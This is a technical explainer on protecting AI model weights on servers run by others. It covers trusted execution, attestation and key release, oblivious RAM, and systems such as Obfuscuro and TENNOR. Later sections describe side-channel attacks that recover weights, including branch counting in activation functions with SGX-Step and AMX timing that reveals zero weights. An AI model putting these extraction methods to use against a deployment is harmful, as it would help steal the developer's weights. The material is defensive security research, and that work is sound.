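# Data-oblivious execution as a protection for model weights on servers run by others

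## What the developer wants to hide and what the operator can see

Data-oblivious execution runs a program so that the order in which it accesses memory and the branches it takes stay the same whatever secret values it handles. Cryptographers use it to protect keys, and since the mid-2010s researchers have also applied it to machine learning on rented computers, where the owner of the machine may want to learn what runs on it. The secret here is a model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, make up a trained model. A developer that rents servers puts those numbers on hardware that someone else controls. Modern processors can encrypt them and isolate them from the machine's administrator, but the administrator can still observe how the program uses memory and how long its steps take. Data-oblivious execution is meant to prevent these observations from revealing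 anything about the weights.

### The parties and the machine

Inference, the running of a trained model, usually involves three parties. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, names them as the model owner, the data owner who sends prompts, and the service provider who supplies the machines. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture hidden from the other two. The data owner likewise wants to keep prompts and answers hidden from the other two, and the provider wants to assure both that it cannot see this information.

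The host operator is whoever controls the physical server and its hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual machines. This is normally the cloud provider, but it may also be a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems and gained many of its powers.

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it, layer after layer, by large tables of weights. In mid-2025 the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines a server with eight NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs), each with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-weight model would need more than three such servers just to hold its weights.

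The weights reach those GPUs in stages. The developer encrypts them and puts the file in cloud storage, where a thief would get only ciphertext. When the service starts, the server copies the file into host memory, which is attached to the main processor (CPU). Software usually decrypts the file there. The weights then cross the PCIe bus, which links the CPU and GPU, into the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the GPU package.

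As Jain, Go and Mahajan explain in *CloakLM* (2026), the GPU reads weights from HBM on every pass through the network and never changes them, so a single loaded copy can serve millions of requests. Fetching two terabytes for each request would leave the GPUs waiting most of the time, so a service keeps its weights loaded for as long as it runs, which can be weeks. During training, the weights change constantly, and developers tend to keep them in a few closely managed clusters. For inference, they copy the finished weights to many rented machines, and anyone who obtains one copy can run or adapt the model without paying for the training.

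The GPU needs the decrypted weights in its memory to multiply by them. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, could keep the weights encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at this scale.

On an ordinary server, the operator can take the weights with very little effort. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider has unrestricted read access to the memory of the virtual machines it runs. An administrator can also alter a workload before it starts. Gu and colleagues explain that when a GPU's confidential mode is off, administrators on the host can read and change its control registers and memory over the PCIe bus. Someone with physical access to the machine can also read and write the memory chips directly,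 or tap the wiring between components. Encrypting the weights in storage does not prevent any of this, because the key also has to pass through memory that the operator can read.

### Trusted execution, attestation and key release

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is processor hardware that isolates and encrypts a workload so that the machine's own administrator should not be able to read it. In its reference text *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, asks for some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter it, or alter the code. Possible outsiders include the host operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

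The protected program's data stays encrypted in the memory chips. When the program needs some of it, the processor fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it with a key that belongs to that workload alone, and works on the plain values inside the chip. It encrypts the results before writing them back to memory. No software on the host, including the hypervisor, can read the key.

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect part of a program in an enclave, and the programmer has to split the application accordingly. Others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs unchanged. Large models need this second kind, called a confidential virtual machine, because NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing works only alongside one. NVIDIA's technology extends the protected area to the GPU, encrypts data that crosses the PCIe bus,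 and blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory.

The operator still runs the machine. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao write that the host creates, pauses and destroys the confidential virtual machine, decides how much processor time and memory it gets, carries its network and disk traffic, and loads the first code that runs in it.

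That last power is why encryption alone is not enough. An operator could start an altered program in the TEE, or the right program outside any TEE, and wait for the developer to send the weights. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware produce a signed report of what is running and where, which a remote party checks before releasing any secret. The report contains a hash of the code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code does), the processor model and the firmware version. The processor signs it with a key fixed in the hardware, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier is the service that appraises it, and the relying party is whoever acts on the result. One of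 the document's use cases is a manufacturer that hands over a machine-learning model, or the key to one already delivered in encrypted form, only after attestation succeeds.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out this key release step by step:

1. A key management service, outside the TEE, holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The program in the TEE opens a secure connection to the service and presents its attestation report, which includes a fresh public key.
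3. The service checks the report. If it passes, the service encrypts the weights' key under that public key and sends it back.
4. Only the program in the TEE has the matching private key, so only it can recover the weights' key and decrypt the file.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the cloud provider also runs the key service, it could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights itself, without involving the TEE. Attestation is also incomplete in practice. ANSSI found in October 2025 that customers of cloud providers' confidential virtual machines could not verify the whole chain of code from first boot onwards, because they did not control the initial code. Vendors are still building the tooling. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported on a scheme from the company OPAQUE for tying weights to approved machines, and noted that its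 public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

### What escapes without anyone reading memory

A side channel leaks information about a secret through an effect of the computation, such as timing, memory addresses or power use, rather than through its output. An electricity meter on the outside wall of a house is a side channel, because a passer-by who sees that it hardly moves for a week can conclude that the family is away without seeing into the rooms.

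The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example from elliptic-curve cryptography, where a program inside a TEE has to multiply a point on a curve by a secret number *n*. A common method works through the binary digits of *n*, doubling for every digit and also adding when the digit is 1. If *n* is 13, or 1101 in binary, the steps are double and add, double and add, double, double and add. An observer who can tell an addition from a doubling by the processor's power draw can read the digits of *n*, even though *n* never leaves the TEE. An observer who can measure only the total time learns less, just the number of 1s, but knowing that three of the four digits are 1s still narrows sixteen candidates to four.

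The Consortium's remedy is to perform a dummy addition for every 0. Each digit then requires one doubling and one addition, so the running time no longer depends on *n*. This is a simple example of data-oblivious execution. The Consortium adds that the power profile would also be identical, which is optimistic. As *Guess My Weight* (2026) explains for neural networks, physical leakage can depend on the numbers the hardware processes, which can differ even when the sequence of operations is fixed.

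For a TEE in a data centre, the side channels that matter first are those that can be exploited without instruments. The host manages the machine's memory, so it can learn which regions a protected program accesses and when. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), a survey, traces the development of these attacks on SGX. The earliest required control of the operating system and revealed only which pages (the blocks in which an operating system allocates memory) a program accessed. Later attacks combined interrupts with observation of the processor's caches to get a finer view. The survey concludes that whoever controls the untrusted software can still extract both access patterns and execution times. The Consortium names the absence of exploitable side channels as a key assumption behind the confidentiality a TEE offers, and divides responsibility for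 preventing them among TEE vendors, other suppliers and application developers.

### Weights, architecture and users' data

Attacks on neural networks target different secrets, and a headline about a "stolen model" may refer to any of them. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, separate the architecture, the parameters and the inputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use "model parameters" for the weights and architecture together, while Mohammadi and colleagues mostly use "parameters" for the weights alone. Mohammadi and colleagues are also inconsistent about what two attacks on CPU caches recovered. In one passage they say "the architecture and parameters", and in another only the network's structure.

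The architecture specifies the number, type and width of the network's layers. It fits on a page, and a rival who has it must still pay for training. Training produces the weights, which run to terabytes. Inputs and outputs belong to the users rather than the developer, and they change with every request while the weights stay fixed.

An attack can expose users' data without exposing the model's weights. In *Privado*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker who sees only the memory accesses of a network in an SGX enclave can guess what an encrypted picture shows. The attacker must control the operating system or tap the memory bus. The guesses were right 97% of the time on handwritten digits and 71% on small colour photographs, compared with 99% and 79% for the networks themselves. The leak came from a common layer whose code took one branch for values above a threshold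 and another for the rest. It was a serious leak of users' data, but it yielded no weights, and Grover and colleagues treated the architecture as public. To stop the leak, they rewrote the code to remove the branch.

The size of the secret also matters. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast the millions or billions of numbers in a network with the short, fixed length of a cryptographic key. A 256-bit key is about sixty billion times shorter than two terabytes of weights, so a channel that leaks a few bits at a time is ruinous for the key but may be nearly useless for stealing the weights. But key release puts such a key inside the TEE, and the operator may already have the encrypted file in its storage, so the code that decrypts the weights needs at least as much care as the code that multiplies by them.

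### The argument in three premises

The idea of combining TEEs with oblivious programs is about a decade old. In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016), Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues designed data-oblivious versions of several learning algorithms for SGX, so that organisations could pool private data on one machine. Grover and colleagues combined enclaves, attestation and oblivious code to keep secrets, including the weights, protected during neural-network inference in the cloud.

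For weights on a rented server, the argument depends on three premises. The first, *independence*, is that the developer can write the program so that its access pattern and timing do not depend on the weights. The second, *limited view*, is that the operator can observe only the access pattern and timing. The third, *isolation*, is that the TEE prevents the operator from reading the weights directly, and attestation proves that the TEE is in place. If all three hold, two models of the same shape look identical to the operator, who learns only public facts such as the model's size.

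The reasoning is sound, but data-oblivious execution protects less than it may seem to. It leaves the architecture exposed, because the shape of the network determines the program's fixed access pattern, which the operator can still see. It also doesn't stop an operator from signing up as a customer and studying the model's answers, which Grover and colleagues set aside as a separate problem.

If the independence premise fails, a programmer can look for the branch or lookup that depends on the weights and rewrite it. If the limited-view premise fails, the problem is harder to repair in software, because the operator can also measure something that varies with the weights' values and that a fixed order of accesses does not hide. If the isolation premise fails, the operator can read the weights directly, and oblivious execution does not protect them.

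Grover and colleagues argued mainly for independence. They left timing to other methods and assumed that SGX kept its guarantees, with no back door in the processor and no stolen keys. Seven years later, ANSSI reviewed the technology and did not accept that assumption for a hostile operator. It concluded that confidential computing is not secure enough against an administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and it advised customers who distrust their provider to choose another or use dedicated hardware on premises they control.

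## What makes a computation data-oblivious

The independence premise requires that the operator see the same thing whatever weights the developer loads. Cryptographers define "the same thing" exactly, and a few coding rules follow from that definition. If a program cannot follow the rules as written, general methods can still hide its memory accesses, but they add overhead.

### The definition

The idea comes from 1980s research on software piracy. A computer's owner can watch which memory locations a protected program uses, and may be able to work out what the program does. *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (Goldreich and Ostrovsky, 1995) calls a machine oblivious if it accesses memory locations in an equivalent sequence for any two inputs with the same running time.

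Newer papers define data-obliviousness in terms of an observer. Let A(x) be the access pattern of a program that runs on a secret x, meaning the addresses it reads and writes, in order, including those from which the processor fetches instructions. The program is data-oblivious if, for any two secrets x and y of the same public size, no observer with bounded computing time can tell A(x) from A(y) noticeably better than by guessing. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this form.

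The definition compares only inputs of the same public size because a program that reads a longer file makes more accesses, and the only way to hide the difference is to pad the shorter file. For a neural network, the architecture would be public, and x and y would be two sets of weights that fit it. A program without randomness meets the definition only if A(x) and A(y) are identical. A program that uses random numbers may produce a different list of accesses on every run, as long as the odds of each list do not noticeably depend on the secret. The definition limits the observer's computing time because the random numbers and the encryption usually come from ciphers that unlimited computing time could break.

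A common way to prove obliviousness is to write a simulator, a program that receives only the public facts and produces a fake access pattern. If nobody can tell the fake pattern from the real one, the real pattern reveals nothing beyond what the public facts already reveal.

Memory encryption leaves the addresses visible. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk et al., 2012) cites an experiment on an encrypted email archive in which someone observing the accesses could infer up to 80% of the search queries. Obliviousness makes the addresses uninformative but doesn't hide the contents, so a protected program also needs encryption.

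### Four rules and what compilers do to them

A secret can become visible to the operator in only a few ways. If the program branches on it, the address of the next instructions depends on the secret. If it sets the number of times a loop runs, it changes the length of the list of accesses. If it serves as an index into a table, it appears directly in the list as an address. So no branch, loop bound or memory index may depend on a secret.

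Under the fourth rule, constant-time code also avoids passing secrets to any instruction whose duration varies with its operands. This rule is needed because A(x) does not record time, and on some processors division takes longer for some numbers than for others, even though the addresses stay the same. All four rules apply only to secrets, so a program may still branch on the batch size or the layer number. Some processors leak secret values even when the code follows all four rules.

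Suppose a program has to return *a* if a secret bit *s* is 1, and *b* if it is 0. The usual code tests *s* and jumps to one of two instructions, which breaks the first rule. The oblivious version turns *s* into a mask *m* that consists entirely of 1s when *s* is 1 and entirely of 0s when *s* is 0, and then computes

(*a* AND *m*) OR (*b* AND NOT *m*).

For example, *a* could be 1100 and *b* could be 1010 in binary. When *s* is 1, the mask is 1111, so the left half gives 1100, the right half gives 0000, and the result is 1100. When *s* is 0, the mask is 0000, so the left half gives 0000, the right half gives 1010, and the result is 1010. In both cases the program reads *a*, reads *b* and performs the same operations in the same order. Intel and AMD processors also have an instruction, CMOV (conditional move), that makes this kind of choice without a jump.

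The same trick hides a table lookup. Let a table hold the eight values 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 in positions 0 to 7, and let the secret index be 5. A direct lookup reads position 5 and returns 9, and an observer who sees the address learns the index, all three bits of it. The oblivious version reads every position and uses a mask to keep only the value it needs:

| Position read | Equal to the secret index? | Value read | Result so far |
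|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | no | 2 | 9 |
| 7 | no | 6 | 9 |

The observer sees only the first column, which is the same for every index. The program has to continue past position 5, because stopping there would reveal the index by how long the loop ran. The lookup therefore takes eight reads instead of one, and in a table of a million entries it would take a million.

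How much scanning a program needs depends on how precisely the operator can observe its memory accesses. Processors move memory in cache lines, usually of 64 bytes. If each of the eight entries takes eight bytes and the table fills exactly one line, an observer who can distinguish only lines cannot tell which entry a direct lookup reads. Some designs rely on this, but they fail against an observer who can distinguish accesses within a line.

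A compiler can undo these protections in ways that the source code does not show. It must preserve the program's results, but not its access pattern. Because the masked expression and the branch return the same value for every input, the compiler may replace the mask with a branch, which is often faster. In the table scan, it may add a jump that skips the read whenever the position does not match, which turns the scan back into a direct lookup.

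Programmers guard against the compiler adding branches by writing the sensitive steps in assembly language, which the compiler leaves alone. Qu and colleagues did this and also switched off compiler optimisation for all their tests as a further safeguard against new branches. They still did not claim that the whole compiled program was oblivious, a claim that requires examining the machine code.

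### Oblivious RAM

Scanning works for a small table, but a program that makes many secret-dependent lookups in a large memory needs a faster method. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which item a program is accessing by making some extra accesses and moving the data around afterwards. Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved that ORAM can run any program obliviously with a slowdown that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the memory size. *OptORAMa* (Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues, 2020) reports that their original construction had a slowdown on the order of log³ *N* for a memory of *N* blocks. It used a series of hash tables, each twice as large as the one before, and reshuffled them at regular intervals.

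Path ORAM, which Stefanov and colleagues first published in 2012, is much simpler. A trusted client requests data from an untrusted server, which stores it as encrypted blocks in a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for a few blocks, for example four, and the client fills any empty space with dummy blocks that look the same as real ones once encrypted. The client privately keeps a position map, which assigns each block to a leaf of the tree, and a stash, which holds the few blocks that currently do not fit in the tree. Every block outside the stash is somewhere on the path from the root to its assigned leaf.

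To read a block, the client does the following:

1. It looks up the block's leaf in the position map and assigns the block a new leaf at random.
2. It reads every bucket on the path from the root to the old leaf, and puts the real blocks in the stash.
3. It takes the block it wants from the stash, and changes it if the request is a write.
4. It writes the same path back, with each block from the stash as close to the leaf as its own assigned path allows. It fills the gaps with dummies and encrypts everything afresh.

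*OBFUSCURO* (Ahmad, Joe and colleagues, 2019) includes a tree small enough to trace this by hand. It has four leaves, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each node holds one block. Blocks A, B, C and D start at the four leaves in that order, and the root and the two middle nodes hold dummies. The client wants D. The position map lists D at leaf 11, so the client reads the root, middle node 1 and leaf 11. It then assigns D a new leaf, which happens to be 10. D cannot go back to leaf 11, which is not on the path to leaf 10, but middle node 1 is on both paths, so the client puts D there and writes dummies to the other two nodes.

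Now suppose the client reads D again. The map gives leaf 10, so the client reads the root, middle node 1 and leaf 10, and finds both D and C. This time D's new leaf is 00. The client puts C back in leaf 10 but has to put D in the root, the only node on the paths to both 10 and 00.

| Node | At the start | After the first read | After the second read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | dummy | dummy | D |
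| Middle node 0 | dummy | dummy | dummy |
| Middle node 1 | dummy | D | dummy |
| Leaf 00 | A | A | A |
| Leaf 01 | B | B | B |
| Leaf 10 | C | C | C |
| Leaf 11 | D | dummy | dummy |
| D's assigned leaf | 11 | 10 | 00 |

The server's operator saw the client read and rewrite the path to leaf 11 and then the path to leaf 10. The operator would have seen the same thing if the second request had been for C. In the real protocol the client also draws the starting leaves at random, so for any two requests each of the sixteen possible pairs of leaves is equally likely. Without the new leaf in step 1, the second read of D would have followed the path to leaf 11 again, and the operator would have known that the program used the same block twice.

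Each request reads about *Z* log₂ *N* blocks and writes the same number back, where *Z* is the size of a bucket. For a million blocks and buckets of four, a request moves about 160 blocks, compared with a million for a full scan. The stash stays small. Stefanov and colleagues proved that, with buckets of five, the chance that it holds more than *R* blocks after a given request is at most 14 × 0.6002^*R*, which is less than one in eight billion for *R* = 50. The position map grows with the memory, so for large memories the client stores the map in a second, smaller ORAM, whose own map can go in a third, and so on until the last map is small enough for the client to keep.

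ORAM hides which blocks a program requests, but not how many or when. Its security definition compares only request sequences of equal length, and Stefanov and colleagues explicitly excluded timing. Eskandarian and Zaharia point out in *ObliDB* (2017) that in ordinary database queries, both the addresses and the number of accesses depend on the data, so running a database on top of ORAM does not make it oblivious. A programmer still has to pad the number of requests to a public maximum.

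### Why hiding costs a logarithm

Goldreich and Ostrovsky also proved that an ORAM must slow the program down by at least a factor proportional to log *N*. Their proof assumed that the ORAM only moves blocks, without encoding them, and that it is secure even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!* (2018), proved the bound without either assumption for ORAMs that answer requests one at a time and whose server only stores data.

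Larsen and Nielsen argue that an ORAM must do extra work to be secure. Suppose a program writes a batch of blocks and then reads exactly those blocks back. The client's memory is too small to hold them all, so during the reads it must revisit many server cells that it used during the writes. The server can count these revisits. If a program that read unrelated blocks caused far fewer, the server could tell the two programs apart, so a secure ORAM has to make about as many revisits for every program. Larsen and Nielsen apply this to pairs of neighbouring stretches of requests, with lengths doubling from a single request up to half the whole sequence. There are about log *N* such lengths, and each revisit counts towards only one of them, so the revisits required at each length add up.

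Asharov and colleagues matched the known lower bound with an ORAM whose overhead is proportional to log *N*, without the large blocks that Path ORAM needs to reach that figure. They concede that it suffers from "huge constants", so the result matters more for theory than for practice.

The bound is weaker when the ORAM receives all the requests in advance. *A Logarithmic Lower Bound for Oblivious RAM (for All Parameters)* (2025) proves that, for some combinations of memory-cell and block sizes, an ORAM with the full list beforehand can average far less than one memory access per request, while any ORAM that receives requests one by one needs a number of accesses per request that grows with *N*. A program whose addresses follow a fixed public schedule needs no ORAM, because its accesses reveal nothing secret.

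### When the client runs on the operator's machine

Path ORAM assumes that nobody can watch the client, which is reasonable when the client is a laptop and the server is a storage service. On a rented server with a TEE, the client runs on the operator's hardware, so the operator can observe its accesses. In the example above, the client first looked up D in the position map. An operator who sees it read the map's fourth entry knows that the program is accessing D, and the random paths through the tree no longer hide anything. Accesses to the stash leak information in the same way.

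Mishra and colleagues met this problem when they built *Oblix* (2018), a search index that runs its ORAM client in an SGX enclave. Their solution, which they called double obliviousness, makes the client's accesses to its own memory oblivious as well as its accesses to the server's. The simple way to do this is to replace each client lookup with a scan, as in the table of eight entries. That is slow, so they redesigned the step that writes blocks back to the tree. They also added dummy reads to hide from observers whether an item came from the client's cache or from outside. With these measures, Oblix retrieved the top ten results for a key from about 16 million records in 12.7 milliseconds.

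A confidential virtual machine keeps all of its memory inside the protected area, but Qu and colleagues assume that the host can still see which pages and cache lines it accesses. Under that assumption, moving the whole ORAM into the TEE encrypts the position map but doesn't hide which entry the client reads.

### Obfuscuro and the secret program

Obliviousness usually protects the data that a publicly known program processes. Obfuscation protects the program from an attacker who may choose its inputs and see its outputs but should learn nothing else about how it works. A model developer who wants to hide the architecture as well as the weights needs something closer to obfuscation.

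Ahmad and colleagues built Obfuscuro to obfuscate ordinary programs on Intel SGX. They assumed the operator can see which cache line each access touches, every branch target and the total running time. Their compiler cuts the program into blocks of 64 bytes, the size of one cache line, and stores code and data in two Path ORAM trees. To run a block, Obfuscuro fetches it through ORAM, copies it to a fixed 64-byte area and executes it there. Every block makes exactly one data access, real or dummy, to another fixed area, and every jump leaves from the same place. The ORAM client scans its whole position map with CMOV instructions. After the program finishes, Obfuscuro runs dummy blocks until the total number of blocks run reaches a preset limit, so short and long programs take the same time.

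On a desktop processor from Intel's Skylake generation, the test programs ran 83 times slower on average than in plain SGX. Ahmad and colleagues give a 51-fold slowdown in their introduction, but that figure comes from simulating a faster design that keeps the stash in processor registers. They simulated it because no SGX machine of the time had large enough registers. Even the simulated registers would have limited the tree to 256 megabytes, nearly eight thousand times less than two terabytes of weights.

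To test for timing leaks, Ahmad and colleagues ran several programs 100 times each, for 30,000 blocks per run, and found that the ranges of their running times largely overlapped. A single measurement is therefore uninformative, but an operator who can repeat the run many times might still find a difference in the averages. Ahmad and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every timing leak. They also excluded power and electromagnetic measurements, along with the Spectre and Meltdown attacks on processors.

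Ahmad and colleagues compared Obfuscuro's slowdown with that of homomorphic encryption, which needs no trusted hardware. Under homomorphic encryption, the server never has the key, so it cannot branch on a secret or use one as an address, and the computation is oblivious by construction. Citing earlier work, they put the slowdown for a string search at about twelve orders of magnitude, compared with two for Obfuscuro. These figures are old, and the protection differs, because homomorphic encryption still holds if the processor's maker made a mistake, whereas Obfuscuro depends on SGX to keep the contents of memory secret.

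### TENNOR and the gain from specialised designs

Obfuscuro is slow partly because it treats every program alike. A design for a single computation can use what is known about that computation's memory accesses. Researchers have built such designs for several kinds of machine learning, including designs for GPUs and for large embedding tables. Qu and colleagues built TENNOR to train neural networks with very wide output layers on CPUs inside an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine. Their networks sort texts into as many as 325,000 categories, and each category has its own output neuron, a unit with its own set of weights.

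Computing all those neurons for every input would be slow, so programs such as SLIDE, a training system for CPUs, compute only the few that are likely to respond strongly. SLIDE finds them with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar items in the same bucket of a table. It hashes the input and computes the neurons in the matching bucket. The operator can see which bucket the program opens, and that depends on the input.

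TENNOR keeps the buckets and hides which ones it needs. For each batch of inputs, it proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the same number of bucket labels for every input, and writes each label to a fixed place in a list of requests.
2. It goes through every bucket in the table in order. For each one, it compares the label with a fixed number of requests, and copies the neurons into those that match. A masked choice makes the accesses the same whether or not a request matches.
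3. It trains the copied neurons, sorts the copies in a fixed order of comparisons to merge duplicates, and goes through the table again to write the results back.

Dummy neurons pad all buckets to the same size. The core of the design is the same scan as in the eight-entry example, on a much larger table, but one pass serves the whole batch. Qu and colleagues also replaced SLIDE's fifty hash tables with one and searched several neighbouring buckets for each input. Using one table cut the memory for the tables by a factor of 50, and in separate tests without the secure parts, accuracy stayed close to SLIDE's.

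Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with a version of SLIDE that stores its neurons and buckets in Path ORAM. TENNOR was 13 to 470 times faster with batches of 32 inputs. The largest gain came on the largest dataset, where one batch took TENNOR about 26 minutes and the SLIDE version 208 hours.

Part of this gain comes from differences other than better hiding, since the ORAM version ran on one thread with fifty hash tables, while TENNOR ran on 8 to 44 threads with one table. With 8 threads, the gain on the largest dataset was 157-fold. On the two smaller datasets, batches of 64 reduced the gains to between 10-fold and 33-fold. However, the ORAM version did less to hide its accesses, because SLIDE's own code still branched on the data, so the comparison may understate how slow a fully oblivious ORAM version would be.

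The speed-up is also relative to ORAM, which is very slow. At 26 minutes per batch, one pass through the largest dataset would take 24,364 hours, or nearly three years, a figure Qu and colleagues extrapolated from 1,280 inputs. The networks in their accuracy tests had between ten million and somewhat over a hundred million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models.

Qu and colleagues' security proof uses a simulator that receives only public facts, such as the architecture, batch size and number of training steps. The training data and weights are both secret. The version they measured reveals which features of an input are non-zero, but they estimate that hiding this would add at most 0.07% to the running time.

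The proof covers only the algorithm's access pattern. Qu and colleagues put timing and power analysis out of scope, along with attacks that restore an old state of the machine or deny service. A host operator can still measure running time, however. TENNOR's fixed loops remove the most obvious timing differences, but there is no proof that they remove all of them. The theorem also does not cover the compiled program, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to inspect the machine code and measure its timing on the processor that will run it.

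## Whether a neural network's memory accesses depend on its weights

Most of a neural network's computation is already data-oblivious, although nobody designed it to be, because the program reads every weight whatever its value. When memory accesses do depend on the weights, the cause is usually a small piece of code between the multiplications or a shortcut that skips some of them.

### The same addresses for any weights

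Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Its four weights are in memory at addresses 100 to 103, the inputs at 104 and 105, and the outputs go to 106 and 107. Each output is the sum of the two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. The inputs here are 4 and 5, and two models of the same shape process them:

| Step | Addresses | Model A (weights 2, −1, 0, 3) | Model B (weights 7, 1, 1, −2) |
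|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read 100 and 104 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | read 101 and 105 | 8 + (−1 × 5) = 3 | 28 + (1 × 5) = 33 |
| 3 | write 106 | 3 | 33 |
| 4 | read 102 and 104 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 5 | read 103 and 105 | 0 + (3 × 5) = 15 | 4 + (−2 × 5) = −6 |
| 6 | write 107 | 15 | −6 |

An operator who watches the memory sees only the column of addresses, which is the same for both models and for any other four weights. Real libraries split large matrices into blocks and distribute them among processor cores, but the blocks are determined by the sizes of the matrices, which are part of the architecture.

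*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this fixed access pattern a "constant-time computation paradigm" and gives it as the reason people believed that a TEE kept weights safe from the usual side channels. The paper's own attack compares ciphertexts, so fixed addresses do not stop it. Grover and colleagues reached much the same view of the access pattern in 2018.

Calling the matrix product "constant-time" is slightly too strong. It has no branch, loop bound or memory index that depends on a weight, but whether it meets the fourth rule, about instructions whose duration varies with their operands, depends on the processor. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on x86 processors that take longer to process numbers extremely close to zero. On such a processor, two models could produce identical lists of addresses and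 still differ in running time.

### Branches, zeros, experts and early exits

After each multiplication, a network passes the results through an activation function. The simplest common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It leaves Model A's outputs, 3 and 15, unchanged, but turns Model B's 33 and −6 into 33 and 0. If the code uses a branch to replace negative numbers, the operator sees a different access pattern for each model on the same inputs.

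The branch depends on the weighted sum, which depends on both the weights and the inputs. Grover and colleagues used the branch, along with a model they could query freely, to guess what a stranger's encrypted picture showed. Spielman and colleagues used it to learn the weights by choosing the inputs. Few accesses in a network depend on the input alone, because after the first multiplication nearly every number depends on both. An exception is the first step of a language model, which reads one row of a table for each token (a word or part of a word). The addresses of those rows reveal the text but not the weights.

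A program could also save work by skipping multiplications by zero. For model A, whose third weight is 0, it could leave out step 4. The list of addresses would then show which weights are zero, whatever the input. If the program instead skips zeros among the intermediate results, the list depends on both the weights and the inputs.

A processor can take a similar shortcut without any change in the program. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) timed AMX, the matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors, on a Xeon Gold 5420+. A thousand multiplications took 54,005 clock cycles on average when the operands contained no zeros, 45,953 when half the entries were zero, and 38,747 when all were. A user on the same server without administrator rights could send inputs to a single-layer network and time the replies. After 50 minutes, this correctly identified which of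 64 weights were zero, but did not reveal the values of the others.

Dizani and colleagues reported the effect to Intel in May 2024, and Intel confirmed it. They write that running the network inside SGX makes no difference. They could measure the effect clearly only when the AMX unit had been idle between multiplications, so they propose keeping the unit active, which uses 2.6% to 12.3% more power. A busy inference server might leak less for the same reason, though they did not measure one. They also found that AMX does not have the older leak from numbers close to zero.

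In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The program reads only the chosen experts' weights, and the choice depends on both the token and the router's weights. Qu and colleagues hide a similar choice in TENNOR by scanning the whole table, and hiding expert routing likewise requires reading weights that the token doesn't need. It is less clear how much an observer could work out about a router's weights from its choices. Spielman and colleagues and Dizani and colleagues both tested networks without experts, so their results don't answer this question.

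Some networks also stop early when an intermediate layer already gives a confident answer. This counts as a leak under the strict definition of data-obliviousness, because two models with different weights can stop at different layers on the same input. Yuan and colleagues dismiss this case in a footnote, arguing that the exit point depends only on the final prediction and does not leak weights. The leak is small, since one run of a network with 64 possible exits can reveal at most six bits, and much of that may be information about the input.

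### Recovering weights from an activation function

Spielman and colleagues tested whether a branch in an activation function is enough for an attacker to steal weights. They ran TensorFlow Microlite, a small library for microcontrollers, inside an SGX enclave. Their main network predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias (a constant added to the weighted sum), for a total of 1,200 secret numbers.

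The attacker in this experiment had full control of the operating system but no physical access to the machine. The attacker knew the network's architecture and the enclave's code, could choose any inputs, including extremely large ones, and did not need to see the network's outputs. SGX-Step, a published tool that interrupts an enclave after every instruction, let the attacker count how many instructions the program executed on each page of memory.

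The first layer used the exponential function as its activation. The version in Intel's SGX library runs different code for different ranges of input and can end in eleven ways. For inputs above about 88.7, for example, the result is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, and the function stops after 17 instructions. An attacker who counts the instructions can therefore learn which range the weighted sum fell into. A single observation reveals very little, but the boundaries between the ranges are public and the attacker controls the inputs, so repeated queries can narrow down a weight by binary search.

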